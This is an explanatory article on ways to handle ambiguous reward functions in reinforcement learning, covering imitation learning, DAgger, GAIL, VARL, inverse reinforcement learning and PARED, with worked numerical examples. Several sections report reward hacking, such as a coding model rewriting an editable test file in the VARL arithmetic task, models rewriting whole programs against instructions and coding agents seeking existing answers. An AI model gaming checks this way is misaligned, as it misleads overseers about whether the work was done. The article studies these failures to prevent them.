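# Remedies for ambiguous reward functions: imitation, intermediate evaluation and human feedback

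## Why a written reward leaves the goal ambiguous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and chess, robots that handle objects, and the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Designers have to choose a rule for what earns reward, but a rule short enough to write down leaves out much of what they care about, and training pushes the system towards whatever the rule rewards. Researchers have proposed several ways to convey what the rule omits. The system can copy people or infer their goals from their behaviour. Designers can score its work along the way as well as at the end, or have a person judge and correct it during training.

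### Policies, rewards and returns

During training, the system repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action that changes the situation, and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and it may pick one action or assign probabilities to several. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task. It could be a robot's walk across a room, a language model's answer built up word by word, or a language model's work on a company's code over several hours.

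The score for a whole trajectory is its return. In the simplest case the return is the plain sum of the rewards, but most designers discount the later ones. They multiply a reward that arrives at step t by γᵗ, where γ (gamma) is a number a little below 1:

return = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. It also makes a quick success worth more than a slow one, which matters in the example below.

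All of this depends on the reward hypothesis, the idea that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of notes on Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, presents this as a core axiom of the field, then raises the question of why it is called a hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that a suitable reward exists, and the designer still has to find it.

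### The cup and the vase

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a room. Its designers give it a reward of 10 for delivering the cup and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The direct route takes four steps but knocks over and breaks a vase, while the route around the vase takes six. The returns are 10 × 0.99⁴ = 9.61 for the short route and 10 × 0.99⁶ = 9.41 for the long one, so a well-trained robot breaks the vase. The learning algorithm has worked perfectly, but saving two steps adds 0.19 to the return and the reward function has no penalty for breaking the vase.

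The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper argued that a reward covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. A system that maximises such a reward may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

A penalty for breaking the vase would fix this case. A penalty of c at step 2 is discounted to 0.98c, so the short route returns 9.61 − 0.98c, and the robot takes the long route if c is above about 0.2. But Amodei and colleagues point out that there may be many kinds of "vase". The robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance.

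One possible remedy is to penalize the robot for any change, and the same paper works through several versions of this idea. If the penalty grows with the difference between the room's current state and its starting state, the robot does best to resist every change, including those that other people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have been had the robot stayed passive. But the designers then have to define "passive", and a robot that suddenly stops moving while holding a heavy box could cause harm. A third version penalizes the robot for its capacity to influence things. This can make it worthwhile to smash the vase early, because the robot then has one fewer thing it could break later. The paper presents all of these as open research problems, and a good general penalty may yet exist, but the attempts show that "leave everything else alone" is itself hard to write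 down.

### A wrong reward and an undecided one

The cup example contains two different faults, and they call for different cures.

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward as written and what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it more precisely. A written reward is misspecified when it ranks outcomes in a different order from the true objective, though the exact values can differ without causing misspecification. The written reward in the cup example is misspecified because it ranks the short route above the long one, while the owners of the vase prefer the long one.

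Reward ambiguity means that several different rewards fit everything the designers have said or shown. Suppose the designers give up on writing rules and instead demonstrate the six-step route around the vase by walking it themselves. A vase penalty of 0.5, 5 or 5,000 would explain their walk. So would a reward that ignores the vase and gives a point for stepping on a rug along that route. Some differences between rewards are harmless, since doubling every reward changes no choice. The others matter as soon as the robot leaves the room it learned in. The table adds a second room, where the way around the vase takes twenty steps instead of six.

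| Charge for the vase | Return, short route | Room with a 6-step detour (return 9.41) | Room with a 20-step detour (return 8.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.61 | breaks the vase | breaks the vase |
| 0.5 | 9.12 | goes round | breaks the vase |
| 5 | 4.71 | goes round | goes round |

A demonstration in the first room rules out a vase penalty of zero, unless the rug explains the behaviour, but it cannot distinguish a penalty of 0.5 from one of 5. Those two penalties lead to opposite behaviour in the second room. The right penalty depends on how much the owners care about the vase, and their actions so far do not show the exact amount.

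People can often detect a misspecified reward by the damage it causes, and then correct it. Ambiguity can remain after many such corrections, because each one rules out some candidate rewards but leaves others. It becomes misspecification when a person or an algorithm chooses the wrong reward from those that remain.

### Goodhart's law and the KL penalty

An imperfect measure does little damage unless it is optimised hard. Goodhart's law, inspired by the work of the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The primer *AI Safety 101* gives the example of a Soviet nail factory that made tiny nails, little better than thumbtacks, when planners paid by number, and useless lumps of steel when they paid by weight. The same can happen in training. Wang and colleagues describe how a high score usually goes with good work early on, but strong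 optimisation then moves the policy towards unusual behaviour that the scorer has rarely encountered, where the score no longer tracks quality. The result is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward as written without doing what the designers intended. For example, a program in a boat-racing game circled for points and never finished the race. Reward hacking persists in recent models. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every frontier coding model tested tried to find existing answers to hard problems instead of working them out.

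Designers who distrust their reward can limit how far training chases it. In language models the usual device is the KL penalty, a charge on the policy for drifting away from a reference policy, which is typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each behaviour's new probability to its old one, averaged over the behaviour of the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy assigns more probability to behaviours that were rare under the old one. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the old policy.

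Suppose the robot has the original reward, which subtracts nothing for breaking the vase, and the reference policy takes the short route and breaks the vase in 10% of attempts. The best policy under the penalty for departing from the reference policy multiplies the old probability of each route by e^(return/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 1, broken vases rise from 10% to about 12% of attempts. With β at 0.05, they rise to about 84%. A high β therefore keeps the robot close to the reference policy, which helps only as much as that policy was good, because the penalty contains no information about vases. If the reference policy had broken the vase in 90% of attempts, the same penalty would have slowed the robot in learning to go round it under a corrected reward.

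### Four ways to supply what the reward leaves out

In May 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano described this difficulty as the reward engineering problem, a name he took from Daniel Dewey. A learner acts in an environment and leaves a transcript of what it did, which the designers must turn into a reward between 0 and 1. They can consult an overseer, who is smarter than the learner and makes good decisions, as often as they like. The problem is how to compute the reward so that the learner's best strategy is to make good decisions too. Christiano knew of three basic approaches. He thought all three were promising, but he found serious problems with each, even with unlimited access to such an overseer.

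In direct supervision, the overseer reads a transcript and scores it, or compares two transcripts and picks the better one. Supporters argue that judging behaviour is easier than specifying it, because anyone who sees that the robot has broken a vase can give it a low score without having thought of vases beforehand. A reward model makes the method practical by learning from a limited number of human judgements to predict the rest. A person who watches the robot as it learns can also stop it before it breaks the vase.

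Christiano worried that an overseer may lack the information to judge a learner's work, and that being cleverer than the learner would help little. For example, a learner trained to draw original pictures might copy an existing one with a few changes. It needs to look at only one picture to do this, but the overseer may have to consider every existing picture to catch the copy. The designers could also train the learner to explain how it produced the drawing. But an honest explanation will sometimes lower its score, so training it to explain honestly conflicts with training it to score well.

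In imitation learning, the overseer does the task, and the learner trains to produce transcripts that look like the overseer's. Supporters claim that a demonstration conveys unwritten rules as well as written ones. For example, a person walks around a vase without thinking about it, and a faithful copy will do the same, even though nobody specified a penalty for breaking it.

Imitation causes trouble when the learner is less able than the person it copies. Christiano imagined an overseer who stacks blocks quickly and whose tower stands 99% of the time. The learner is clumsier, and its tower falls whenever it stacks quickly. It would do best to go slowly, but the overseer never does. An imitator is therefore more likely to stack quickly and fail, because that at least matches what the overseer does 1% of the time.

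Inverse reinforcement learning infers from the overseer's transcripts a reward that the overseer's behaviour comes close to maximising, then trains the learner on that reward. Supporters expect more from it than from copying, because a learner with the right goal could act sensibly in a room where nobody has given a demonstration, and might even find a better route than the demonstrator's.

Inferring a reward function from an overseer's behaviour brings back the full problem of reward ambiguity. If the overseer always builds a perfect tower, a learner that cannot make its tower both tall and stable has no way to tell which matters more. Christiano thought there was a bigger problem. A reward function that scores transcripts does the same job as a direct supervisor, so inferring it from behaviour does not make a plagiarised picture any easier to catch.

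**Scoring intermediate steps.** A fourth proposal changes when the judgement arrives, whereas Christiano's options concern where it comes from. It adds evaluation checkpoints, points before the end of a task at which something or someone scores progress. One argument for checkpoints is that they speed up learning. According to the course notes *Lecture Reward Engineering*, a reward that comes only at the end, such as a game won or lost, leads to slow learning, too much exploration, and difficulty working out which of many earlier actions deserve the credit. Supporters also claim that checkpoints make it possible to judge how the work is done. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer alone can give the same mark to careful reasoning and to a guess with invented reasoning attached. In the cup example, a check on delivery misses the broken vase, while a check after step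 2 could catch it. However, *Lecture Reward Engineering* also warns that supplementary rewards may hurt performance or lead to reward hacking.

Designers can combine the four, so the disagreement among their supporters is mostly about how much weight each can bear. It turns on four questions:

- Does human behaviour reveal what people want? Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning both need it to, at least roughly, and people are sometimes clumsy, hurried or mistaken about the quickest way across a room.
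- Do step-by-step judges reduce reward hacking, or does each new checkpoint give the system one more score to inflate?
- Can evaluators tell good work from work that looks good? Direct supervision stands or falls on this, and so does any reward model that learns from the evaluators' verdicts.
- Do the remedies hold when the learner is more capable? Christiano assumed an overseer smarter than the learner, and the plagiarised picture was hard to catch even then.

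## Copying human behaviour instead of writing a reward

Imitation learning trains a system to do what a person does, so it picks up unwritten rules, such as going round the vase, as well as the written one. The best argument for it is that it leaves the system nothing to exploit, because training only measures how well the system predicts a fixed set of recorded actions, which nothing the robot does in the room can change. The textbook chapter *Learning from imitation* gives a similar safety reason for preferring imitation, which is that the system should reach the goal in the way the demonstrator intends. Imitation also has practical advantages. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that for many tasks, such as grasping an object, a demonstration is simple while a good reward is hard to design. Imitation also doesn't require exploring by trial and error,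 which makes training more stable.

All this assumes the copy is accurate. Much of the research on imitation concerns copies that go wrong even though the demonstrator was good.

### Behavioural cloning

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. Designers record demonstrations as pairs of situations and actions, then use supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the action from the situation. In its usual form, training looks for the policy π that maximises

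Σ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action a in situation s, and the sum runs over every step of every demonstration. Suppose a person walks round the vase ten times, nine times on the left and once on the right. If the policy goes left with probability p, these ten choices contribute 9 log p + log(1 − p) to the sum, which is highest at p = 0.9. The clone therefore makes each choice as often as the person did, and goes right one time in ten whether that walk was a sensible alternative or a slip.

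Supervised fine-tuning applies the same formula to language models. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. Many chatbots learn to follow instructions this way, from example responses.

Imitation can fail when the demonstrator and the model know different things. *Learning from imitation* describes people who write example conversations and rarely ask questions whose answers are common sense. A model that copies them will also rarely ask, even though it lacks the answers, and may instead invent facts in the same confident tone. A model that knows more than its demonstrator learns to ignore the extra knowledge.

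### How small errors compound

A clone is trained on situations that the demonstrator reached, but once it acts for itself, its own actions can lead it to different ones. A robot that drifts a few centimetres towards the vase may be standing where no demonstrator ever stood, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and can take it further off course.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) sets out the classic bound on the effect of a clone's mistakes. If the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty of at most 1, then over T steps the clone's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to εT². One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that may go badly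 afterwards.

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, εT² is 100. This is the largest loss possible in a 100-step task, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is pessimistic, but losses can still grow much faster than the length of the task. A clone that has a 1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers from its first error loses, on average, about half a step in a 10-step task and about 37 steps in a 100-step task. The loss is roughly seventy times as large for a task ten times as long.

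The bound is much lower if the clone has the same error rate in the situations it reaches itself. The added cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a step, u is about 1 and the bound for the same task falls from 100 to 1. A robot that has wandered off its route can step back onto it, but for a robot that has fallen down the stairs, u may be as large as T, and the bound is then no lower than before.

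### DAgger

To get a low error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the designers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task, and the designers record every situation it reaches. The expert can take some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor policy does not spend the whole attempt stuck.
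3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action that the expert would have taken there.
4. The designers add the new labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The data gradually fills with situations that the learner's mistakes produce, along with the expert's actions for recovering from them. Ross and colleagues proved that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an added cost of about uTε. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. It may be higher than the error rate on the expert's situations alone, since awkward situations can be harder to learn.

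One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, with a human driver as the expert. Plain cloning did not improve as the driver recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In a version of Super Mario Bros., cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so the clones had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert labelled those positions with the action it would take, and later policies learned to get out.

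DAgger's guarantee depends on the quality of the expert's labels, but the expert has to judge the right action while the learner is in control. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues cite earlier findings that people mislabel situations and grow tired under these conditions. Participants in their driving simulator taught a car to reach an orange ball by cloning, by DAgger and by a third method. The third method first had each person correct sixteen prepared drives for which the right steering was known. It used these corrections to learn how that person tended to err, for example by over-correcting or reacting late, and adjusted their later labels to compensate. Cars trained on the adjusted labels reached the ball significantly more often than cars trained by either other method.

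### When plain cloning is enough

The εT² bound made cloning look like a poor choice for long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the penalty arises because earlier analyses measured error by counting wrong actions step by step. They instead measured the fraction of attempts in which the clone departs from the expert at all. Until the first disagreement, the two face the same situations, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting, and the move to the clone's own situations adds no error. An attempt loses reward only if it contains a disagreement, and then it loses at most R, the largest total reward available.

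They then proved that training on the log-likelihood keeps such attempts rare. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies that the clone could have learned. The length of the task does not appear. With 1,000 possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the clone loses at most about 8.5% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. (A neural network can represent far more than 1,000 policies, so the figure is only an illustration.) If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, which is the rate that DAgger achieves when recovery is easy. No method can do better on every problem of this kind, even if it can query the expert.

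The result holds if the clone can represent the expert's policy exactly, the clone uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern systems do, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert sometimes varies and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² again, and querying the expert does not remove that problem in general.

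Experiments matched the theory where its conditions held. The clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, but it did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings need a more complex expert. The experts in these tests were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so the first condition held by design.

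Human demonstrators respond to things that the camera does not show, and they vary from one attempt to the next. In the kart experiment, the learner was a linear rule applied to a thumbnail image, so it could hardly reproduce a human driver exactly. This may be part of why extra laps did not help. Foster and colleagues expect querying the expert to remain useful in practice for some problems. They constructed a problem in which the expert's first action is very hard to copy but a mistake is easy to correct at the next step.

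### Copying the wrong cue

Suppose the people who walk around the vase always cross a rug on the way. A robot could predict their steps very well by following the rug. If someone later moves the rug beside the vase, the robot may walk into the vase. This fault is called causal confusion, in which the robot learns a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of the action's cause.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives alone, nothing turns the light on and it fails to brake for a pedestrian. A clone that cannot see the dashboard has to watch the road, and it drives well.

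Extra information can make an imitation policy worse by giving it a false cue to rely on. The usual test on held-out demonstrations won't reveal the problem, because the false cue still works there. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment that compared two policies in a realistic driving game, one that saw the car's recent path and one that did not. Lower perplexity means better prediction of the demonstrator's actions.

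| Policy | Perplexity on held-out demonstrations | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with the history predicted the demonstrator's actions better but drove much worse. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the previous action to the input in five standard control tasks and games. Clones given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as clones without it, or never did.

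The proposed remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of the inputs, then find out which subset contains the true causes of the expert's actions. One version asks an expert about the situations where the candidate policies disagree most. The other lets the candidates act and compares their total rewards. On two control tasks, the second version recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts. It also worked on the Atari games, where asking the expert was ineffective. But it needs a reward for each attempt, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

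Later work has found several forms of the same fault. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that see past observations and learn to repeat their last action. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to steer the clone towards the relevant parts of an image. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), robots that take spoken or written instructions can learn to ignore the words and act on the camera view alone. The same paper reports that each form has needed its own fix, apart from the general but laborious remedy of querying the expert, as DAgger does. None of the specific fixes has been shown to work on another form. More demonstrations of the same kind are unlikely to help much because they contain the same false cue.

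### Adversarial imitation

Cloning compares single actions in the demonstrator's situations. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a method, known as GAIL, that also compares the situations the learner reaches, without asking an expert to label them. It trains two networks against each other. The policy attempts the task, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given pair of situation and action came from the learner and not the expert. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy. The discriminator tries to raise the following quantity, and the policy tries to lower it:

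E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The first two terms measure how well the discriminator distinguishes the learner from the expert. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its actions are, and λ sets the weight of that term. If even the best discriminator does no better than chance, the learner reaches each situation, and takes each action there, as often as the expert does. When the learner drifts from the expert's behaviour, the discriminator can distinguish them more easily, so training corrects the drift.

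Ho and Ermon derived generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) from inverse reinforcement learning. They proved that inferring a reward from the expert and then training on it is equivalent to matching the expert's situations and actions, so an algorithm can match them directly. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning, because GAIL never recovers a reward function.

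In tests on nine simulated control tasks, GAIL usually beat cloning when demonstrations were scarce. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task. GAIL's main drawback is that it needed about as many practice attempts as it had taken to train the experts by reinforcement learning.

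Part of the original argument for imitation also doesn't hold for GAIL, because the policy trains to improve the discriminator's score and could learn to exploit it. As a safeguard, the discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest behaviour, so behaviour that it misclassifies in one round becomes a training example in the next.

### VARL: a check on the result and a check on the manner

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined this idea with a verifiable reward, meaning a reward that an automatic check computes, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training on such a check alone can produce answers that pass for the wrong reasons. Fine-tuning on demonstrations alone produces answers that look right but are often wrong. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two signals:

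reward = V(y) × D(φ(y), x)

V(y) is 1 if the answer y passes the check and 0 if it fails. D is the discriminator's probability that the answer to prompt x came from the demonstrations, so a high D is good here. The function φ extracts the features of the answer that the discriminator takes as input. A failed answer gets a reward of 0, whatever its D. A correct answer with D = 0.8 gets 0.8, and an answer that passes by an obvious trick, with D = 0.02, gets only 0.02.

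The discriminator scores any trick lower as the policy uses it more often. An ideal discriminator gives an answer the score ρ/(ρ + π), where ρ is how often that kind of answer appears among the demonstrations and π is how often the policy produces it. Suppose cheating answers make up 10% of the demonstrations and 90% of the policy's passing answers. A cheating answer then scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one scores 0.9, which pushes the policy back towards honest answers.

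On three tasks, Damani and colleagues compared VARL with the starting model, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on the check alone, and training on the discriminator alone.

| Task | Automatic check | Result with VARL | Result with the check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python programs | Unit tests | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with small edits | Similar accuracy, but it rewrote whole programs |
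| Writing stories | An AI judge prefers the story to a human one | Win rate rose from 2% to 22%, with varied stories | Slightly higher win rate, but narrower and less human stories |
| Arithmetic puzzles with a flawed check | A test file that the model can edit | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with 1% hacking | Hacking above 96% |

In the bug-fixing task, every model had instructions to correct the code, not rewrite it. The model trained on the tests alone rewrote it anyway, while VARL's edits were about as small as those of human programmers. In the story task, more than half the stories from the model trained on the judge alone had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Fine-tuning on human stories lowered the win rate because the model lost track of the story and repeated itself. Damani and colleagues attribute this to compounding error.

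The arithmetic task was a direct test of reward hacking. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, for example 2, 29 and 54 to make 56, and return its solution together with an unchanged test file. The check ran the solution against whatever test file the model returned, so the model could pass by rewriting the test. A model trained on this check alone soon stopped solving the puzzles and rewrote the test instead. A KL penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model did not prevent this at any strength tested. Under VARL, hacking rose briefly around step 30 of training and then fell almost to zero, and true accuracy came close to that of a model trained on a check it could not tamper with. Fine-tuning alone and the discriminator alone each led to little hacking but also little improvement on the puzzles.

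The demonstrations for this task came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them contained the hack. Copying their style exactly would have kept some of the cheating, so VARL did better than would be expected from matching alone. When Damani and colleagues added the two signals instead of multiplying them, hacked answers still received the full reward for passing, and results on the arithmetic task were much worse. On bug fixing, the choice made little difference.

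These models are small by current standards, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to systems that can find subtler hacks. The designers also had to choose by hand what the discriminator would see. When it read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, a superficial cue, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. Summaries of plot, characters and style worked better. In the arithmetic task, the discriminator could see the test file, where the cheating took place, but a hack that left no trace in the chosen features would still go unpenalised. Training was also unstable and needed several engineering measures to stabilise it. Damani and colleagues do not claim that VARL will always prevent reward hacking. Each of their tasks supplied at least 15,000 training examples, and they leave settings with few demonstrations to future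 work.

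## Inferring the intended reward from human evidence

A robot that only copies demonstrations has little to guide it in a room where nobody has given one. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from the demonstrations that the robot can also use in a new room. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) argued that this approach suits reinforcement learning as a whole, because the field takes the reward function to be "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

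If an inferred reward is simple enough, people can also read it and object before a robot acts on it. A robot that is unsure of the reward also has a reason to ask, while one with a fixed reward gains nothing from asking. Suppose the cup robot is in the room with the twenty-step detour and thinks a vase penalty of 0.5 and a penalty of 5 are equally likely. The short route returns 9.12 or 4.71, about 6.9 on average, while the detour returns 8.18 either way, so the robot should take the detour. If it asks first, half the time it will learn that the penalty is 0.5 and take the short route for 9.12, and otherwise it will still get 8.18. This raises its average return to 8.65, a gain of 0.47, so the robot should ask whenever asking reduces its return by less than that.

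### Working back from behaviour to a reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Given observed, optimal behaviour, the task is to find the reward function behind it. A candidate reward R qualifies if

expected return of the observed policy under R ≥ expected return of every other policy under R

Many rewards pass this test, including one that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. An algorithm therefore needs a rule for choosing among these rewards or a way to work without choosing one.

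Abbeel and Ng managed without. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as whether a car has just hit another or which lane it is in:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The designers supply the features φ, but the weights w are unknown. A policy's expected return is the weighted sum of its feature totals, where each total is the discounted amount of that feature the policy collects over a trajectory, on average. Two policies with the same totals therefore have the same expected return whatever the weights, so a learner that matches the expert's totals does as well as the expert even if the reward remains unknown.

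If the robot's totals are close to the person's, its return will be close too. Suppose a person always delivers the cup and never breaks the vase, while the robot delivers the cup in 95% of attempts and breaks the vase in 2%. Ignoring discounting, the totals are (1, 0) for the person and (0.95, 0.02) for the robot, and the distance between them is √(0.05² + 0.02²), or about 0.054. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the robot's return is within 0.054 of the person's, whether the owners care mostly about the cup or the vase.

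The algorithm finds such a policy in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy by reinforcement learning on those weights, measure its totals, and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds. The number of demonstrations needed to guarantee a good result grows only slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of possible situations. On a 128-by-128 grid with rewards in a few regions, the method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three methods that copied actions.

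They also tried it on a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous, and the learned policies reproduced every style. The weights mostly made sense. For a careful driver who preferred the right-hand lane, a collision had a weight of −0.08 and the right lane had a weight of +0.03. For a driver who tried to hit other cars, a collision had a weight of +0.23.

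The weights for a third driver, who stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone else, are harder to trust. The left lane got −0.28 and the right lane −0.51, but the driver never entered either, so the recording gives no evidence that one was worse. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers performance in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. They did not guarantee that their method would find the true weights, which the robot would need in a new environment.

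### Maximum-entropy inference

People don't choose the best option every time, and their lapses are informative. Someone who cares only slightly about the vase will sometimes take the short cut. Maximum-entropy inference uses this by assuming that better trajectories are more likely but not certain:

P(trajectory) = exp(β × return) / (sum of exp(β × return) over all possible trajectories)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very high, they almost always choose the best option. The name comes from this distribution being the most spread out of all those with the same average return.

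Suppose the robot considers three vase charges equally likely, then watches a person in the first room take the six-step detour in all five trials. For each charge, the formula gives the probability of one detour. The robot raises each probability to the fifth power, then rescales the three results to sum to one to get its new beliefs.

| Vase charge | Chance of a detour (β = 1) | Belief after five detours (β = 1) | Belief after five detours (β = 10) |
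|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 2% | below 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 6% | 44% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 56% |

If the robot assumes the person is fairly erratic (β = 1), five detours in a row are strong evidence that the vase matters a lot. If it assumes the person is reliable (β = 10), even a small penalty would explain the detours, and the robot can hardly distinguish a penalty of 0.5 from one of 5. The conclusion depends on β, which the designers usually have to assume.

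For a language model, the sum in the formula runs over every possible response, which is too many to compute. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided the sum by comparing a model's responses before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy against a reward model. They trained a network to pick out one response from the later version among several from the earlier one by giving each response a score. That score serves as the inferred reward.

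Here the inferred reward describes what training has taught a model, so auditors can use it to look for reward hacking. It correlated at 0.89 or higher with the reward actually used. Beigi and colleagues then split it into small components and looked for those that were unusually active in known cases of hacking. These components identified hacked responses with more than 90% precision. The search needs examples of each kind of hack, so it is less useful for finding hacks that nobody has noticed.

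### PARED: a reward built from eight named features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses a reward simple enough to interpret from the start. Its method, PARED, describes each response by eight features: its length, the shares of five topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. A logistic discriminator, a simple classifier, puts a weight on each feature, its square and each product of two features. The reward is log D, where D, as in VARL, is the discriminator's probability that a response came from the demonstrations. Training repeatedly refits the discriminator to the policy's latest responses, as in GAIL.

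The main test used 4,000 demonstrations from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, half written for adults and half for children. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter model. An AI judge, a language model that scores behaviour in place of a person, compared each trained version with the original. After supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, the model won 79.0% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Running PARED after the fine-tuning raised this to 85.8%, so fine-tuning had not extracted everything useful from the demonstrations. A rival method that trained directly on pairs of demonstrations and model responses reached 82.0% from the same starting point.

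PARED did less well when it started from the original model. Its win rate was 72.1%, worse than fine-tuning alone and about the same as reinforcement learning on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores (72.4%). With only 500 demonstrations, however, PARED from the original model beat fine-tuning by 64.6% to 57.9%. It also beat fine-tuning on a second dataset, by 71.7% to 56.1%. But with a different model on the first dataset, it barely improved on the original (51.7%). After fine-tuning that model, PARED reached 61.8% while the plain average reached 75.9%, so a learned reward does not always improve on an obvious one.

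The readable weights were useful when the policy learned a shortcut. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once and froze it. It gave length a positive weight, and the fine-tuned policy's responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator ranked a demonstration above a response from the policy only about 8% of the time. When they refitted the discriminator during training, responses stayed near 648 tokens. The table gives wins against the original model.

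| Features | Starting point | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| All eight | After fine-tuning | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | After fine-tuning | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Refitting rescued the fine-tuned policy, but dropping length from the features worked nearly as well and also removed the disadvantage of starting from the original model. Much of PARED's success thus depends on the designers' choice of features, which the inference cannot correct. The evidence is also limited because a model wrote the demonstrations and a single AI judge, which may favor certain styles and lengths, decided every comparison.

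### Treating the written reward as evidence

PARED and feature matching both end by training on one reward at a time as if it were right. Other methods keep a range of candidate rewards and make the robot's behaviour reflect the uncertainty about which one is right. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to rewards that designers write by hand.

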